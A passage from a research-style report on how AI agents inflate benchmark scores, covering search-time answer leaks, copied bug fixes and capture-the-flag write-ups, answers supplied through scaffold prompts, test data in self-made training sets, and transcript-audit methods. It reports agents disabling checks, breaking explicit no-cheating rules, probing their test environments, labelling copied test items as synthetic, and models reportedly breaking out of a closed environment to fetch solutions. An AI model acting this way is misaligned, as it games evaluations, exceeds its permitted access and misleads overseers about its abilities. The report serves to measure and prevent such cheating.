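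None of these gaps is a reliable estimate of b − a, the gain from the leak. As with suspected leaks in training data, the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. In a search test, the flagged questions could be harder than average, because an agent probably searches longer when it is stuck and each extra search is another chance to find a copy. They could also be easier, because a question with an unusual name or phrase is easy to search for, which helps the agent find legitimate evidence as well as copies.

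Suppose an agent gets 60% of ordinary questions right. If the flagged questions are harder, it might get 40% of them right without a leak and 60% with one. Comparing the two groups would then show no gap, even though the leak raised accuracy on the flagged questions by 20 points. If the flagged questions are instead easier, and the agent gets 80% of them right with or without a leak, the comparison would show a 20-point gap that leakage did not cause.

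### Blocking the source

Han and colleagues therefore reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Sonar Deep Research also did worse on the flagged GPQA questions, so the comparison between groups had missed a real effect in that case.

This is stronger evidence because both runs use the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the change. The researchers also chose the questions based on which pages the agent retrieved, not on whether it answered correctly. If they had chosen only questions it answered correctly, some of the drop would have come from lucky answers that it didn't repeat.

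Blocking a site is an imperfect way to measure the effect of a leak. The block also removes pages without test answers, which can exaggerate the effect. An agent can still find a copy of the answers on another site, which can hide part of the effect. Search results also vary from run to run, and a second run with the site open would have shown how much accuracy changes without a block.

The inflation formula shows how much the leak raised the score on the whole benchmark. For HLE, c is 0.0336 and b − a is about 15 points, so the increase was 0.0336 × 15, or about half a point. With Sonar Deep Research's 20-point gap, it would be 0.7 points. On a page about models that cheat in evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, reports that blocking Hugging Face lowered performance by about 15%, but doesn't mention that this applies only to the flagged questions. A reader would think the effect on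 the whole benchmark was about 30 times larger than it was.

A difference of half a point rarely matters, but it can change which of two closely scored models ranks higher. Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 led the smaller o4-mini on HLE by only 2.2 points. Half a point would not have reversed that lead, but the leak's true effect could be larger because the program counts only copies on one site.

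### No search, one site and a date cutoff

To look beyond that site, Han and colleagues ran the benchmarks with different limits on what the agents could retrieve: no search, everything except Hugging Face, only Hugging Face, and only pages from before the benchmark's release.

Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of these gains. GPQA scores hardly moved under any condition, which suggests that the underlying models could already answer most of the questions they got right.

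The date cutoff is the most informative of these conditions because a page older than a benchmark can't be a copy of it, though it can be the original source of a question, like the college's exam paper in the pump example. With the cutoff, scores on HLE and SimpleQA stayed well above those without search, so much of the useful evidence was online before the benchmarks existed. But the scores were lower than with unrestricted search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, so pages that appeared after the benchmark's release evidently helped.

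Some of those pages were probably copies on other sites, or papers and blog posts that discuss individual questions. Others may have been legitimate new sources, such as a better explanation of the same topic. Lazaridou and colleagues warned of that kind of drift in 2022. The cutoff can't separate these two kinds of page, so the gap it reveals is closer to an upper limit on the effect of copies than to an estimate of it. Perplexity's filter also depends on the dates that sites give their own pages, and it may let through pages without a date.

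### Leaks in a benchmark made for search

Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks designed for them, such as BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. But BrowseComp has also leaked. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) checked five openly available search agents that do well on BrowseComp. They flagged a run only if the agent's queries or page requests pointed to benchmark material and a language model judged that the returned content closely matched the question. Requiring both avoids the main fault of checking addresses alone. They then blocked access to that material, on the web and in local files, and compared the scores.

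The last two columns of the table compare the formula's prediction with the drop in the overall score. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Agent | Runs with a leak (c) | Accuracy on those runs, routes open (b) | Accuracy on those runs, routes closed (a) | c(b − a) | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
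| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The formula has to fit if only the flagged runs change, so the close match mainly shows that the safeguards had little effect on the agents' other answers. Apodex-mini found leaked answers more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its score fell less with the safeguards on because it could find most of those answers without the leaks. Agents-A1 found leaked answers most often and also depended on them most.

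The order of the five agents stayed the same after the correction. However, Agents-A1 fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, which put it below the 61.6% of Glasseeker-9B, the agent that Pang and colleagues built. They had an interest in that outcome, but they have published their code and models, so others can repeat the test.

Developers sometimes find such leaks in their own results. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists three corrections, all of which followed an improvement in how the company detects what it calls cheating or unintended solutions:

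| Test | Newly flagged answers | Treatment | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, one agent | 3 | marked wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| BrowseComp, several agents working together | 11 | rerun without the leaks, 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| HLE with search and other tools | 3 | score revised | 53.1% | 53.0% |

In the second row, the eleven answers are 0.87% of BrowseComp, so marking them all wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points. The rerun lowered it by only 0.24 because the model could answer eight of the questions without the leaked material. Marking an answer wrong means assuming that a is zero for that question, which is usually too harsh on a strong model. The single agent might likewise have kept one or two of its three answers in a rerun.

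These corrections cover only cases the first round of checks missed. For HLE, Anthropic had already blocked known sources, had another model read every transcript for signs of a leak, and marked confirmed cases wrong. The small changes therefore do not show how often the model came across leaked answers overall.

### Three grades of leakage

A page about a benchmark can contain anything from its name to the full answer key, and its effect on an agent should depend heavily on how much it reveals. In June 2026, researchers who tested deep research agents on six medical benchmarks sorted this content into three grades.

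The mildest is benchmark metadata leakage, in which a search leads the agent to a page that appears to host benchmark material. The detector is again a list of patterns in web addresses, including Hugging Face, GitHub, flashcard and homework sites, benchmark names, and general words such as "quiz", "question" and "test". The word "test" must produce many false alarms in medicine, where it is just as likely to mean a blood test.

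In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the question's context but not its answer. In explicit answer leakage, it retrieves the question together with the answer. To detect explicit answer leakage, a language model checks the retrieved text against the question and the correct answer. Its instructions require a long verbatim match with the question, with the correct answer directly attached. A similar case with a different patient age or lab value doesn't count, nor does a medical guideline from which one could work out the answer.

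The researchers checked this last detector by hand. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, its precision (the share of flagged leaks that were real) was 95%. On the first 160 questions of MedBullets, a smaller set of practice questions, its precision was 100% and its recall (the share of real leaks it flagged) was 83%. The detector flagged only 10 leaks in all of MedBullets, so the recall figure is based on at most 12 real leaks.

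Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose logs include every query, page and reasoning step. This let the researchers record the agent's current answer at each turn, before and after a leak. The table shows the results for explicit answers.

| Benchmark | Leaks | Correct before | Correct after | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 39 | 8% | 90% | 4.21 (2.89 to 6.13) |
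| MMLU, medical subjects | 56 | 18% | 82% | 2.21 (1.54 to 3.18) |
| MedMCQA | 769 | 19% | 79% | 2.27 (2.03 to 2.53) |
| MedXpertQA | 25 | 8% | 48% | 2.49 (1.53 to 4.05) |
| HLE, 149 biology and chemistry questions | 5 | 20% | 100% | 8.92 (2.46 to 32.35) |
| MedBullets | 10 | 0% | 80% | 2.20 (0.99 to 4.86) |

The jump from "before" to "after" overstates the gain from a leak because the researchers counted a turn as wrong if the agent had not yet settled on an answer. The agent might have found the right answer a few turns later without help. In the logs, copying also sometimes failed at first because some websites list the answer options in a different order from the benchmark. The agent then picked the wrong letter and needed another turn or two to correct it.

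The last column comes from a survival analysis, a method that medical statisticians use to study how long patients take to recover or die. Here the event is the agent's arrival at a correct answer. The hazard h(t) is the probability that this happens at turn t if it has not happened before. The researchers fitted the model

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃),

where h₀(t) is the hazard without any leak, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for the three grades of leakage. Each x is 0 until the agent meets that grade of leak and 1 from then on. The hazard ratio for a grade is exp(β). On MedQA it is 4.21 for explicit answers, so if the agent has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer at a given turn, an explicit leak raises that to about 42%. The estimate is above 1 on all six benchmarks, though for MedBullets the interval just includes 1.

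Metadata leakage also looks harmful by this measure, with hazard ratios between 0.45 and 0.85 on five of the benchmarks. This is probably because the agent visits more sites when it can't solve a question, so difficulty again confounds the result. A link to a quiz site seems unlikely to make an agent so much worse. The survival model compares questions at the same turn, which removes only some of this bias. Question-context leakage had mixed effects, and the agent reached correct answers more slowly after it on MedQA and MedMCQA.

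The milder grades are still useful warnings. On four of the five benchmarks with enough data to fit a model, an agent that had seen question context was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the explicit answer at a later turn, so an auditor with a limited budget could start with those runs. But counting suspicious addresses doesn't measure inflation, because accuracy on questions with metadata leakage was higher than on the other questions on four benchmarks and lower on two. Overall, the researchers found that leakage inflated performance by up to 4%.

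### High leakage with little inflation

The same researchers tested three commercial agents on the first 100 questions of MedQA. The companies that make them reveal the pages an agent visited but not its full search log, so the researchers searched those pages for each question and confirmed by hand that the answer was there too.

| Agent | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without search |
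|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 99% | 97% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 93% | 92% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | 87% | not available |

Google's agent found the answer key to 60 of the 100 questions. Han and colleagues' Google agent almost never retrieved a leak, but they looked only for Hugging Face pages, and medical exam questions also appear on many study sites. The two studies were also a year apart.

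Yet the 60 leaks can hardly have raised the score, because the agent got 97 questions right without search and had little left to gain. A difference of two questions could easily be chance. On a hard benchmark, though, finding answer keys could add tens of points.

*SurveyLens* (2026) describes a case in which leakage had little effect for a different reason. In this benchmark, systems write a survey article on an academic topic that already has a published survey by human authors. The auditors flagged every article that cited the published survey, then checked by hand whether a substantial part of the text relied on it. They found such reliance in 85 of 99 articles from Gemini's deep research agent, but in only 8 of 98 from the agent based on Alibaba's Qwen.

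A language model graded the articles on a five-point scale. Gemini's articles averaged 3.71 overall, and the 14 without a leak averaged 3.66. Qwen's averaged 3.15 with or without the leaked articles. The leaked and unleaked articles cover different topics, which may differ in difficulty, and 14 articles are very few. Still, it is plausible that leaks had only a small effect, because the articles were graded on having a sensible outline, good content and suitable references, and there is no single answer to copy.

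Valyu's result on MedQA was clean because its agent searches selected professional sources, including the medical database PubMed, instead of the open web. When the researchers tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark written from PubMed abstracts, they found leaks in 65 of them according to the paper's appendix, or 78% according to its main text. Restricting an agent to reputable sources therefore doesn't prevent leaks if the benchmark's makers used the same sources.

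### Finding answers is what search agents are for

The PubMedQA result raises an objection to this line of research. A doctor who asks whether a treatment works would want the agent to find the study that answers the question. People use search agents because somebody may already have published the answer, and they don't care whether the agent reasons its way there. On this view, an evaluator who blocks the best page is testing a weaker product than the one people use, and the scores that seem inflated reflect good searching.

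This is right for everyday use, where Pang and colleagues accept that looking up benchmark material may be fine. But a test score is meant to predict results on new questions, and most users' questions have no answer key on Hugging Face. If c is 3.4% in the test and close to zero in everyday use, the part of the score that depends on copies will not predict the results users get.

What counts as a leak depends on the purpose of the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that access to an answer is contamination only if it lets the system reach its score without using the ability that the score is meant to show. NIST likewise holds that a valid measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. By this standard, finding the original study is legitimate in a test of medical search. PubMedQA's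 makers, however, intended to test whether a model can interpret research data, and for that purpose the same page gives the answer away.

Open web access undermines HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA as tests of agents. Han and colleagues argue that these benchmarks were written to test knowledge and reasoning, and that their scoring gives no credit for searching well. BrowseComp does test search, but its makers did not intend agents to search for the file containing its answers. Even without leaks during the test, BrowseComp no longer measures only search. Pang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions with no web access, against an average of 1.5% for a group of smaller open models. A model that can already produce a likely answer may search only to confirm it.

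Evaluators shouldn't simply turn search off. In Han and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit of search on HLE and SimpleQA remained after they blocked Hugging Face, and a large part remained with the date cutoff. A test without web access would miss that remaining benefit. Removing copies of the test questions and answers while leaving the rest of the web open comes closer to what users will get.

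Benchmark makers cannot guarantee in advance that agents won't find test questions or answers, because leakage depends on the agent, its tools and the day of the test. Angulo and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report search-time contamination with the score for each run, rather than as a property of the benchmark. Pang and colleagues' results support this, since one agent lost 0.1 points and another lost 5.1 under the same safeguards. NIST points out that publishing only raw scores penalises models that stick more closely to the intended task.

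## Coding and security agents that look up solutions or are handed them

Question-and-answer benchmarks usually leak because somebody uploads a copy. But many benchmarks for coding and security agents use tasks from public events, so the solutions were online before the benchmarks existed.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI no longer uses, tests whether agents can fix real bugs reported in open-source software. Agents start with the code as it was before the fix, but later versions of the project contain the solution. An agent can find the fix in the current code on GitHub or in an up-to-date copy from a package manager, a tool that downloads and installs software. It may also find the fix in the git history, the project's record of changes, if the test environment includes changes made after the bug report.

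Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" exercises from past hacking competitions. Competitors break into a program or decipher a file to find the flag, a secret string that proves they succeeded. After a competition, organisers and competitors often publish write-ups of the solutions, some of which include the flag. The date cutoff that Han and colleagues applied to search results would filter out few of these fixes and write-ups, because they are typically older than the benchmark.

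### Transcript reviews at CAISI

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reviewed transcripts of its past evaluations to see how often agents had taken such shortcuts. The transcripts record an agent's messages, its commands and the results. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, sort the cases into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it passes the automatic scoring without doing the task, for instance by disabling a check that its code fails.

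CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so language models read them first. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Several reviewer models receive the transcript, the agent's score, the intended solution, and a list of known shortcuts with examples of what does and does not count.
2. Each reviewer reports any shortcut it finds, with the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10.
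3. The system averages the reviewers' scores and keeps cases with an average of at least 5.
4. People check every case in which a shortcut appears to have produced a successful solution.

Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable on security exercises, where designers hide flags in so many ways that a legitimate solution can look like a trick. The table shows what remained after the human check.

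| Benchmark | What the agents did | Category | Share of runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | found flags or write-ups online | solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | read a newer version of the code | solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | produced the required effect without the intended security flaw | grader gaming | 4.8% |

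Hamin and Edelman present these rates as lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. The rates are also averages over models that behaved very differently. On Cybench, CAISI found four successful lookups, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its predecessor o3. It found none by the other models, several of which were older and weaker. Both lookups on SWE-bench Verified came from o3, which attempted 498 tasks once each, so its rate was 0.4%. On the same benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 4 viewed some later changes in the git history but never the fix itself.

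The rates also exclude failed attempts, which were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, but none of the guesses were correct.

### Cursor's sealed repositories

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, from Cursor, reports a much higher rate on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark built from the history of public projects. Cursor sells an AI coding tool and trains a model for it, Composer 2.5. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, Max, without knowing which had passed. It found that Opus had located the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the runs, and had taken it from the git history in 9%. In 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

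Cursor then reran the benchmark after replacing each project's git history with a single starting version and blocking internet access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The drop for Opus is large, but much smaller than it would have been if Opus had needed every fix it retrieved. The 63% of successful runs that retrieved the fix make up about 55% of all runs. Without those successes, Opus's score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell to 73.0%, so Opus could apparently solve around three quarters of those bugs without the published fix. In the inflation formula, c was about 0.55, but b − a was only about 26 points. This estimate is rough because the block also removed legitimate help, such as documentation, and because some results would have changed in any second run.

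Jain also compares more models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. The table shows some of the results in percent, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets.

| Model | Standard environment | Strict environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
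| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard environment but by only 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions depended on the open environment. When Cursor closed the environment, Composer 2.5 also fell from ninth to last of the 18 model settings that Jain lists.

Cursor has an interest in these results because they discredit the public alternatives to CursorBench, the benchmark it built from private code and prefers for testing models. But its own model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says Composer's standard score there is not reliable.

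The size of the drop also depends on the set-up. Agents looked for published fixes more often when Cursor prompted them to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used older copies of the test environments, made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later changes from the git history. Newer copies would stop agents from finding fixes in that history, the smaller of the two routes, but not on the web.

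### Answers in the prompt

In these cases the agent looked for the answer, but an agent can also receive one before it starts. The software between a model and its task, often called a scaffold, writes the prompt, runs the model's commands and returns the results. If the scaffold includes a test answer in the prompt, the model doesn't need to search for it.

In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania found this on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. They built Meerkat, an auditing tool that groups similar transcripts and then has an agent investigate the suspicious groups, and applied it to 1,264 successful runs from seven high-scoring scaffolds.

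The top entry, ForgeCode, used Claude Opus 4.6 and passed 81.8% of its runs. Its scaffold automatically loaded a file called AGENTS.md into the model's prompt. Developers commonly use files with this name to give a coding agent guidance about a project, and much of the text that Stein and colleagues could see was ordinary guidance, such as installation advice. But the file was not part of the benchmark, and on two tasks it evidently supplied the answer.

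One task asked for the best-performing model on a leaderboard for Scandinavian languages as of August 2025. In all four successful runs, the agent first did real research, but this did not lead it to the answer it eventually gave. It then read a file that listed the expected answer and recorded that an earlier run had scored zero for giving a different one. The agent submitted the answer from the file and checked it against the same file.

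The other task asked the agent to work out from 10,000 rows of data which variables influenced which. In all five successful runs, the agent skipped the analysis and wrote down the correct set of six links. In one, it said at the start that it would use the "known correct" structure from its guidelines. For this task, the transcripts do not show the file's contents, because the scaffold had put them in the system prompt. Readers can tell from a prompt log which examples a model received only if the log includes the system prompt.

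These nine runs are the clearest evidence so far of test answers reaching a model through its prompt. How much they contributed to ForgeCode's lead is less certain. The scaffold's 364 passes at a rate of 81.8% imply 445 runs, so counting the nine as failures would lower the score by 2 points, to 79.8%. For a broader estimate, Stein and colleagues replaced the results of every run that referred to the file with those of the next-best scaffold using the same model. That lowered the score to 71.7%, which would have moved ForgeCode from first place to fourteenth.

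The second figure is correct only if the file's whole benefit was illegitimate, but some of the runs probably gained from ordinary advice. The first is correct only if the auditors found every leaked answer, which is also doubtful because many transcripts were incomplete, people checked only some of the suspicious ones, and the result depended on which model did the auditing. Meerkat found only one of the two compromised tasks with GPT-5.4 and neither with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

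Stein and colleagues attribute the answers in the file to the developers, but Terminal-Bench's maintainers say that ForgeCode's agent writes the file itself at the start of a run and in several cases had downloaded the solution from the internet. The remark about an earlier failed run suggests that the text drew on a graded attempt, though an agent could perhaps have found a published record of one. Either way, the model began work with the answer in its prompt.

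The maintainers rescored the affected runs to zero and announced new rules for the leaderboard. Every successful run must now include a transcript, and an AI judge will check all the transcripts. A run scores zero if the agent exploits a loophole, most often by finding the solution online. The maintainers remove the whole entry if the people who submit the agent change the benchmark or supply information about particular tasks.

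The maintainers had already removed two other entries. One developer had stored solutions inside its agent's program and later apologised. The other had uploaded the test files with its agent, which it said was an accident, and the maintainers invited it to resubmit.

### Telling agents not to look

Rules for developers do not stop an agent from searching. An easy remedy is to tell the agent not to, and Dreadnode, which sells a platform for AI security work, tested how well that works in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). The company gave 22 models from seven developers the 23 medium-difficulty exercises in Cybench, with web search and 30 minutes per exercise.

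Every model attempted every exercise once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The baseline prompt had no rule about looking things up. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the exercise legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them meant automatic failure. A language model then audited every transcript, and a program searched for telltale patterns the model might have missed. The model reviewed any disagreements, and a person settled those that remained.

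| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Successful runs | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Successful runs with cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| All runs solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

(The standard column leaves out one model, Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without attempting the exercises.)

The instructions clearly helped, but under the severe prompt eight models still cheated in at least one successful run. In seven cases, an agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Web lookups fell from 161 runs to 25, but runs in which the agent looked for answers in its own test environment rose from 15 to 20. Runs therefore need auditing even when the prompt includes a rule against cheating.

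In a shorter blog post with the same title, Kouremetis (2026) adds that the prompt increased cheating in four models. In the paper, Kouremetis and colleagues treat such increases as noise. Each model made only one attempt per exercise, and they estimate that chance alone can shift a model's result by about four of the 23 exercises.

They also report that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. That figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed ten exercises at baseline, only two of them without cheating. The calculation assumes that the model couldn't have passed any of the others without cheating, but the rest of their data suggests otherwise. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 solved nine exercises without cheating, and the number Claude Opus 4.8 solved without cheating rose from eight to 20.

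The same holds for the 21 models with results under both prompts. They had 205 successes at baseline and 204 under the standard prompt, but successes without cheating rose from 130 to 174. Their raw score at baseline was 42.4%, and their score without cheating under the standard prompt was 36.0%. This difference of about 6 points is a better estimate of the inflation than the 15-point difference between the raw score and the score without cheating at baseline. It could still be somewhat off, since the instruction may also have discouraged useful research.

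The inflation was concentrated in a few exercises. On three of them, all 20 baseline successes involved cheating, and the models solved them only once without cheating under the two stricter prompts combined, so they seem to have needed the write-up. On two others, every baseline success also involved cheating, but the models solved them nine times without it under the severe prompt, so using the write-up was often just quicker.

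An agent may look up an answer even after solving the exercise. Stein and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.4 worked out how to break into a Cybench target but found no flag in its environment. It submitted the flag from a published write-up, but the benchmark used a different flag, so the answer was wrong.

Blocking internet access is a stronger safeguard than a written rule, but it can also fail. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to get the solutions to a security benchmark.

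### Why the Cybench rates differ

CAISI's 0.3% and Dreadnode's 37.1% are both Cybench figures, but they measure different things. Stein and colleagues also audited a public collection of Cybench transcripts and got a figure between the two.

| Audit | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | success due to a flag or write-up found online | all runs | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | success through cheating, mostly a write-up or published solution | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
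| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | success in a run with any forbidden search or probe | 210 successful runs | 37.1% |
| The same runs | the same | all 506 runs | 15.4% |

Using CAISI's denominator lowers Dreadnode's rate to 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate. Part of the remaining gap comes from the definitions, because Kouremetis and colleagues count a search for a write-up even if it returned nothing, whereas CAISI counted a shortcut only if it produced the solution.

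The models also matter, since all of CAISI's cases came from o3 and GPT-5, while Dreadnode tested mostly newer models. Dreadnode's agents had purpose-built tools for searching the web and reading pages, whereas CAISI's had to reach the internet through general programming tools. The two groups also used different selections of exercises, with CAISI running all 40.

Another possible reason, according to Kouremetis and colleagues, is that other evaluators' prompts already discouraged cheating. But CAISI reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench prompts did not prohibit looking up flags or write-ups, so this can't explain the gap with CAISI's rate. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Newer models with better search tools seem likely to account for much of the difference, which would make CAISI's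 rate a poor guide to current agents.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models in its own security exercises, which have explicit rules, and every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. In Dreadnode's experiment, the same model tried to cheat in 56.5% of runs at baseline, 30.4% with the standard prompt and 8.7% with the severe one. AISI's figure falls within that range, but it covers any action outside the rules, not just looking up answers.

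Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. But results can differ within one model family. In Dreadnode's baseline runs, the rate of cheating attempts rose from 30.4% for Opus 4.6 to 43.5% for Opus 4.7 and 65.2% for Opus 4.8, the same order as in Cursor's results.

When AISI asked the models about their actions, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them cannot replace reading the transcripts.

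### What a working programmer would do

The objection that search agents are meant to find answers applies here too. Programmers fixing a bug search the web and use a published fix if they find one.

Here too, a score should predict results on new problems. CAISI points out that a coding agent working on a real bug can't look ahead and copy somebody else's solution.

This answer is right for new bugs, but companies often run old versions of open-source software, and for them the best repair may well be to find and apply the official fix. The open-environment score measures how well an agent handles bugs with published fixes, and the strict score measures how well it handles the rest. Suppose that one in ten of a company's bugs has a published fix, and that the bugs are otherwise like those in SWE-bench Pro. Going by Cursor's figures, Opus 4.8 Max would solve roughly 0.1 × 87.1 + 0.9 × 73.0,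 or 74.4%, of them, which is much closer to the strict score than to the open one.

Removing internet access altogether also blocks legitimate uses. CAISI saw agents install software, read documentation and consult a public database of factorised numbers, which helps with code-breaking exercises. It now runs coding tests offline but allows security agents to install packages and visit approved sites. Jain likewise accepts that some tests should leave access open, provided that evaluators decide what they want to measure and report the set-up.

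When agents have open web access, auditors have to distinguish research from looking up the answer. Kouremetis and colleagues allow searches for a general technique, such as a known type of attack on encryption, but not searches that combine the competition's name with details of the exercise. If a search for a technique returns a write-up of the exercise, they count it as cheating only if the agent opens the page. A system that automatically copies search results into its prompt as worked examples would include the write-up without a separate decision to open it, even though the query was legitimate.

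## Agents that collect their own training data

An agent can also use what it finds on the web to train another model. The scripts it writes for this can show whether and how test questions got into the training data.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, studied agents that do this whole job alone. Each agent had to raise a small base model's score on one benchmark. A base model can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. The agent had open internet access and ten hours on one H100, a processor commonly used for AI training, but was given no training data or starter code.

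The researchers paired each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, for a total of 28 pairs. The benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA, HumanEval, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), BFCL (calling software functions), the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, and an easier subset of HealthBench (medical conversations). They ran most of the leading agents three times on each pair, or 84 runs per agent, and most of the others once on each pair.

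The prompt prohibited the agent from training on the benchmark's test data ("neither questions, nor answers"), changing the evaluation script or starting from a different model. But the agent could run that script any number of times, and the script scored the model on the benchmark's own test questions, so the agent had access to those questions for the whole ten hours.

After each run, an AI judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex read the agent's code. It checked whether the agent had trained on benchmark data and whether the submitted model came from the assigned one. The agent could look at test questions and train on similar datasets that did not overlap with the benchmark. Training on test questions with different answers counted as a violation, and so did cases where the judge could not tell whether the data overlapped. If the judge found a violation, the run received the score of the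 untrained base model.

Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without further training, or 18.1% with a few solved examples in the prompt, and their developers' instruction-tuned versions scored 51.1%.

### Four routes from the test to the training data

The audit produced 23 contamination flags across five agents. Rank and colleagues describe four routes to contamination, and the pump question from the invented benchmark can illustrate them.

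Most often, the agent loaded the benchmark itself as training data. In the pump case, it would download the 1,000 questions and train on them. MiniMax M2.5 did this with all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit.

Some agents copied test items into data they called synthetic. For example, a script that supposedly invents problems about tanks might include the pump question from the test, with its answer of 75 minutes. Opus 4.6 wrote a script that did this for BFCL and labelled two examples as exact copies of test samples 69 and 70. For HumanEval, it once added "_custom" to the function names but kept the logic, descriptions and tests the same.

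An agent can also generate data from the failures it observes in an evaluation. For example, if the model gets a question about a pump wrong, the agent might write 50 new problems about pumps and tanks. Opus 4.6 did this with BFCL, going through the failures by sample number. Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's evaluation files and wrote training data to match their topics and grading criteria. HealthBench grades answers against those criteria, so they are close to an answer key.

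This route is the hardest to classify. Developers routinely study a model's errors and collect data to fix them, but they are supposed to use a validation split. If they use test items instead, the score will probably rise more than the model's ability on new questions, even though no test question appears in the training data. The rules were also less clear here, since the judge's instructions allowed agents to view test questions.

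Finally, an agent can download a dataset that someone else derived from the benchmark, like the merged file that contained the pump question. For training, the agent Opus 4.6 used CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a programming dataset that includes problems derived from HumanEval.

### A "train" subset with the test questions in it

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) gives a model a request and a description of a software function, and the model must write the correct call with exact values. For example, if a user asks for the temperature in Oslo in Celsius, the answer might be `get_weather("Oslo", "celsius")`.

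On Hugging Face, BFCL's evaluation data is in a subset called "train". The benchmark's makers may not have chosen this label, because Hugging Face's software by default treats files without a named split as "train". An agent that searches for BFCL training data will find this subset, and the name suggests that using it is allowed. AgenticDS, the dataset search system that relies on such labels, could also mistake evaluation data for training data, and a similar split error affected Soofi S, a released model.

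GPT-5.1 Codex Max made this mistake with three of the four base models, training them on BFCL's evaluation data. It had 12 runs on BFCL, three for each model, but Rank and colleagues don't say how many were affected, so the number could be anywhere from three to nine. The agent was allowed to view the test questions, so it could have caught the error by searching the training rows for a few of them. Most agents avoided the problem by using other function-calling datasets, such as Glaive and Hermes.

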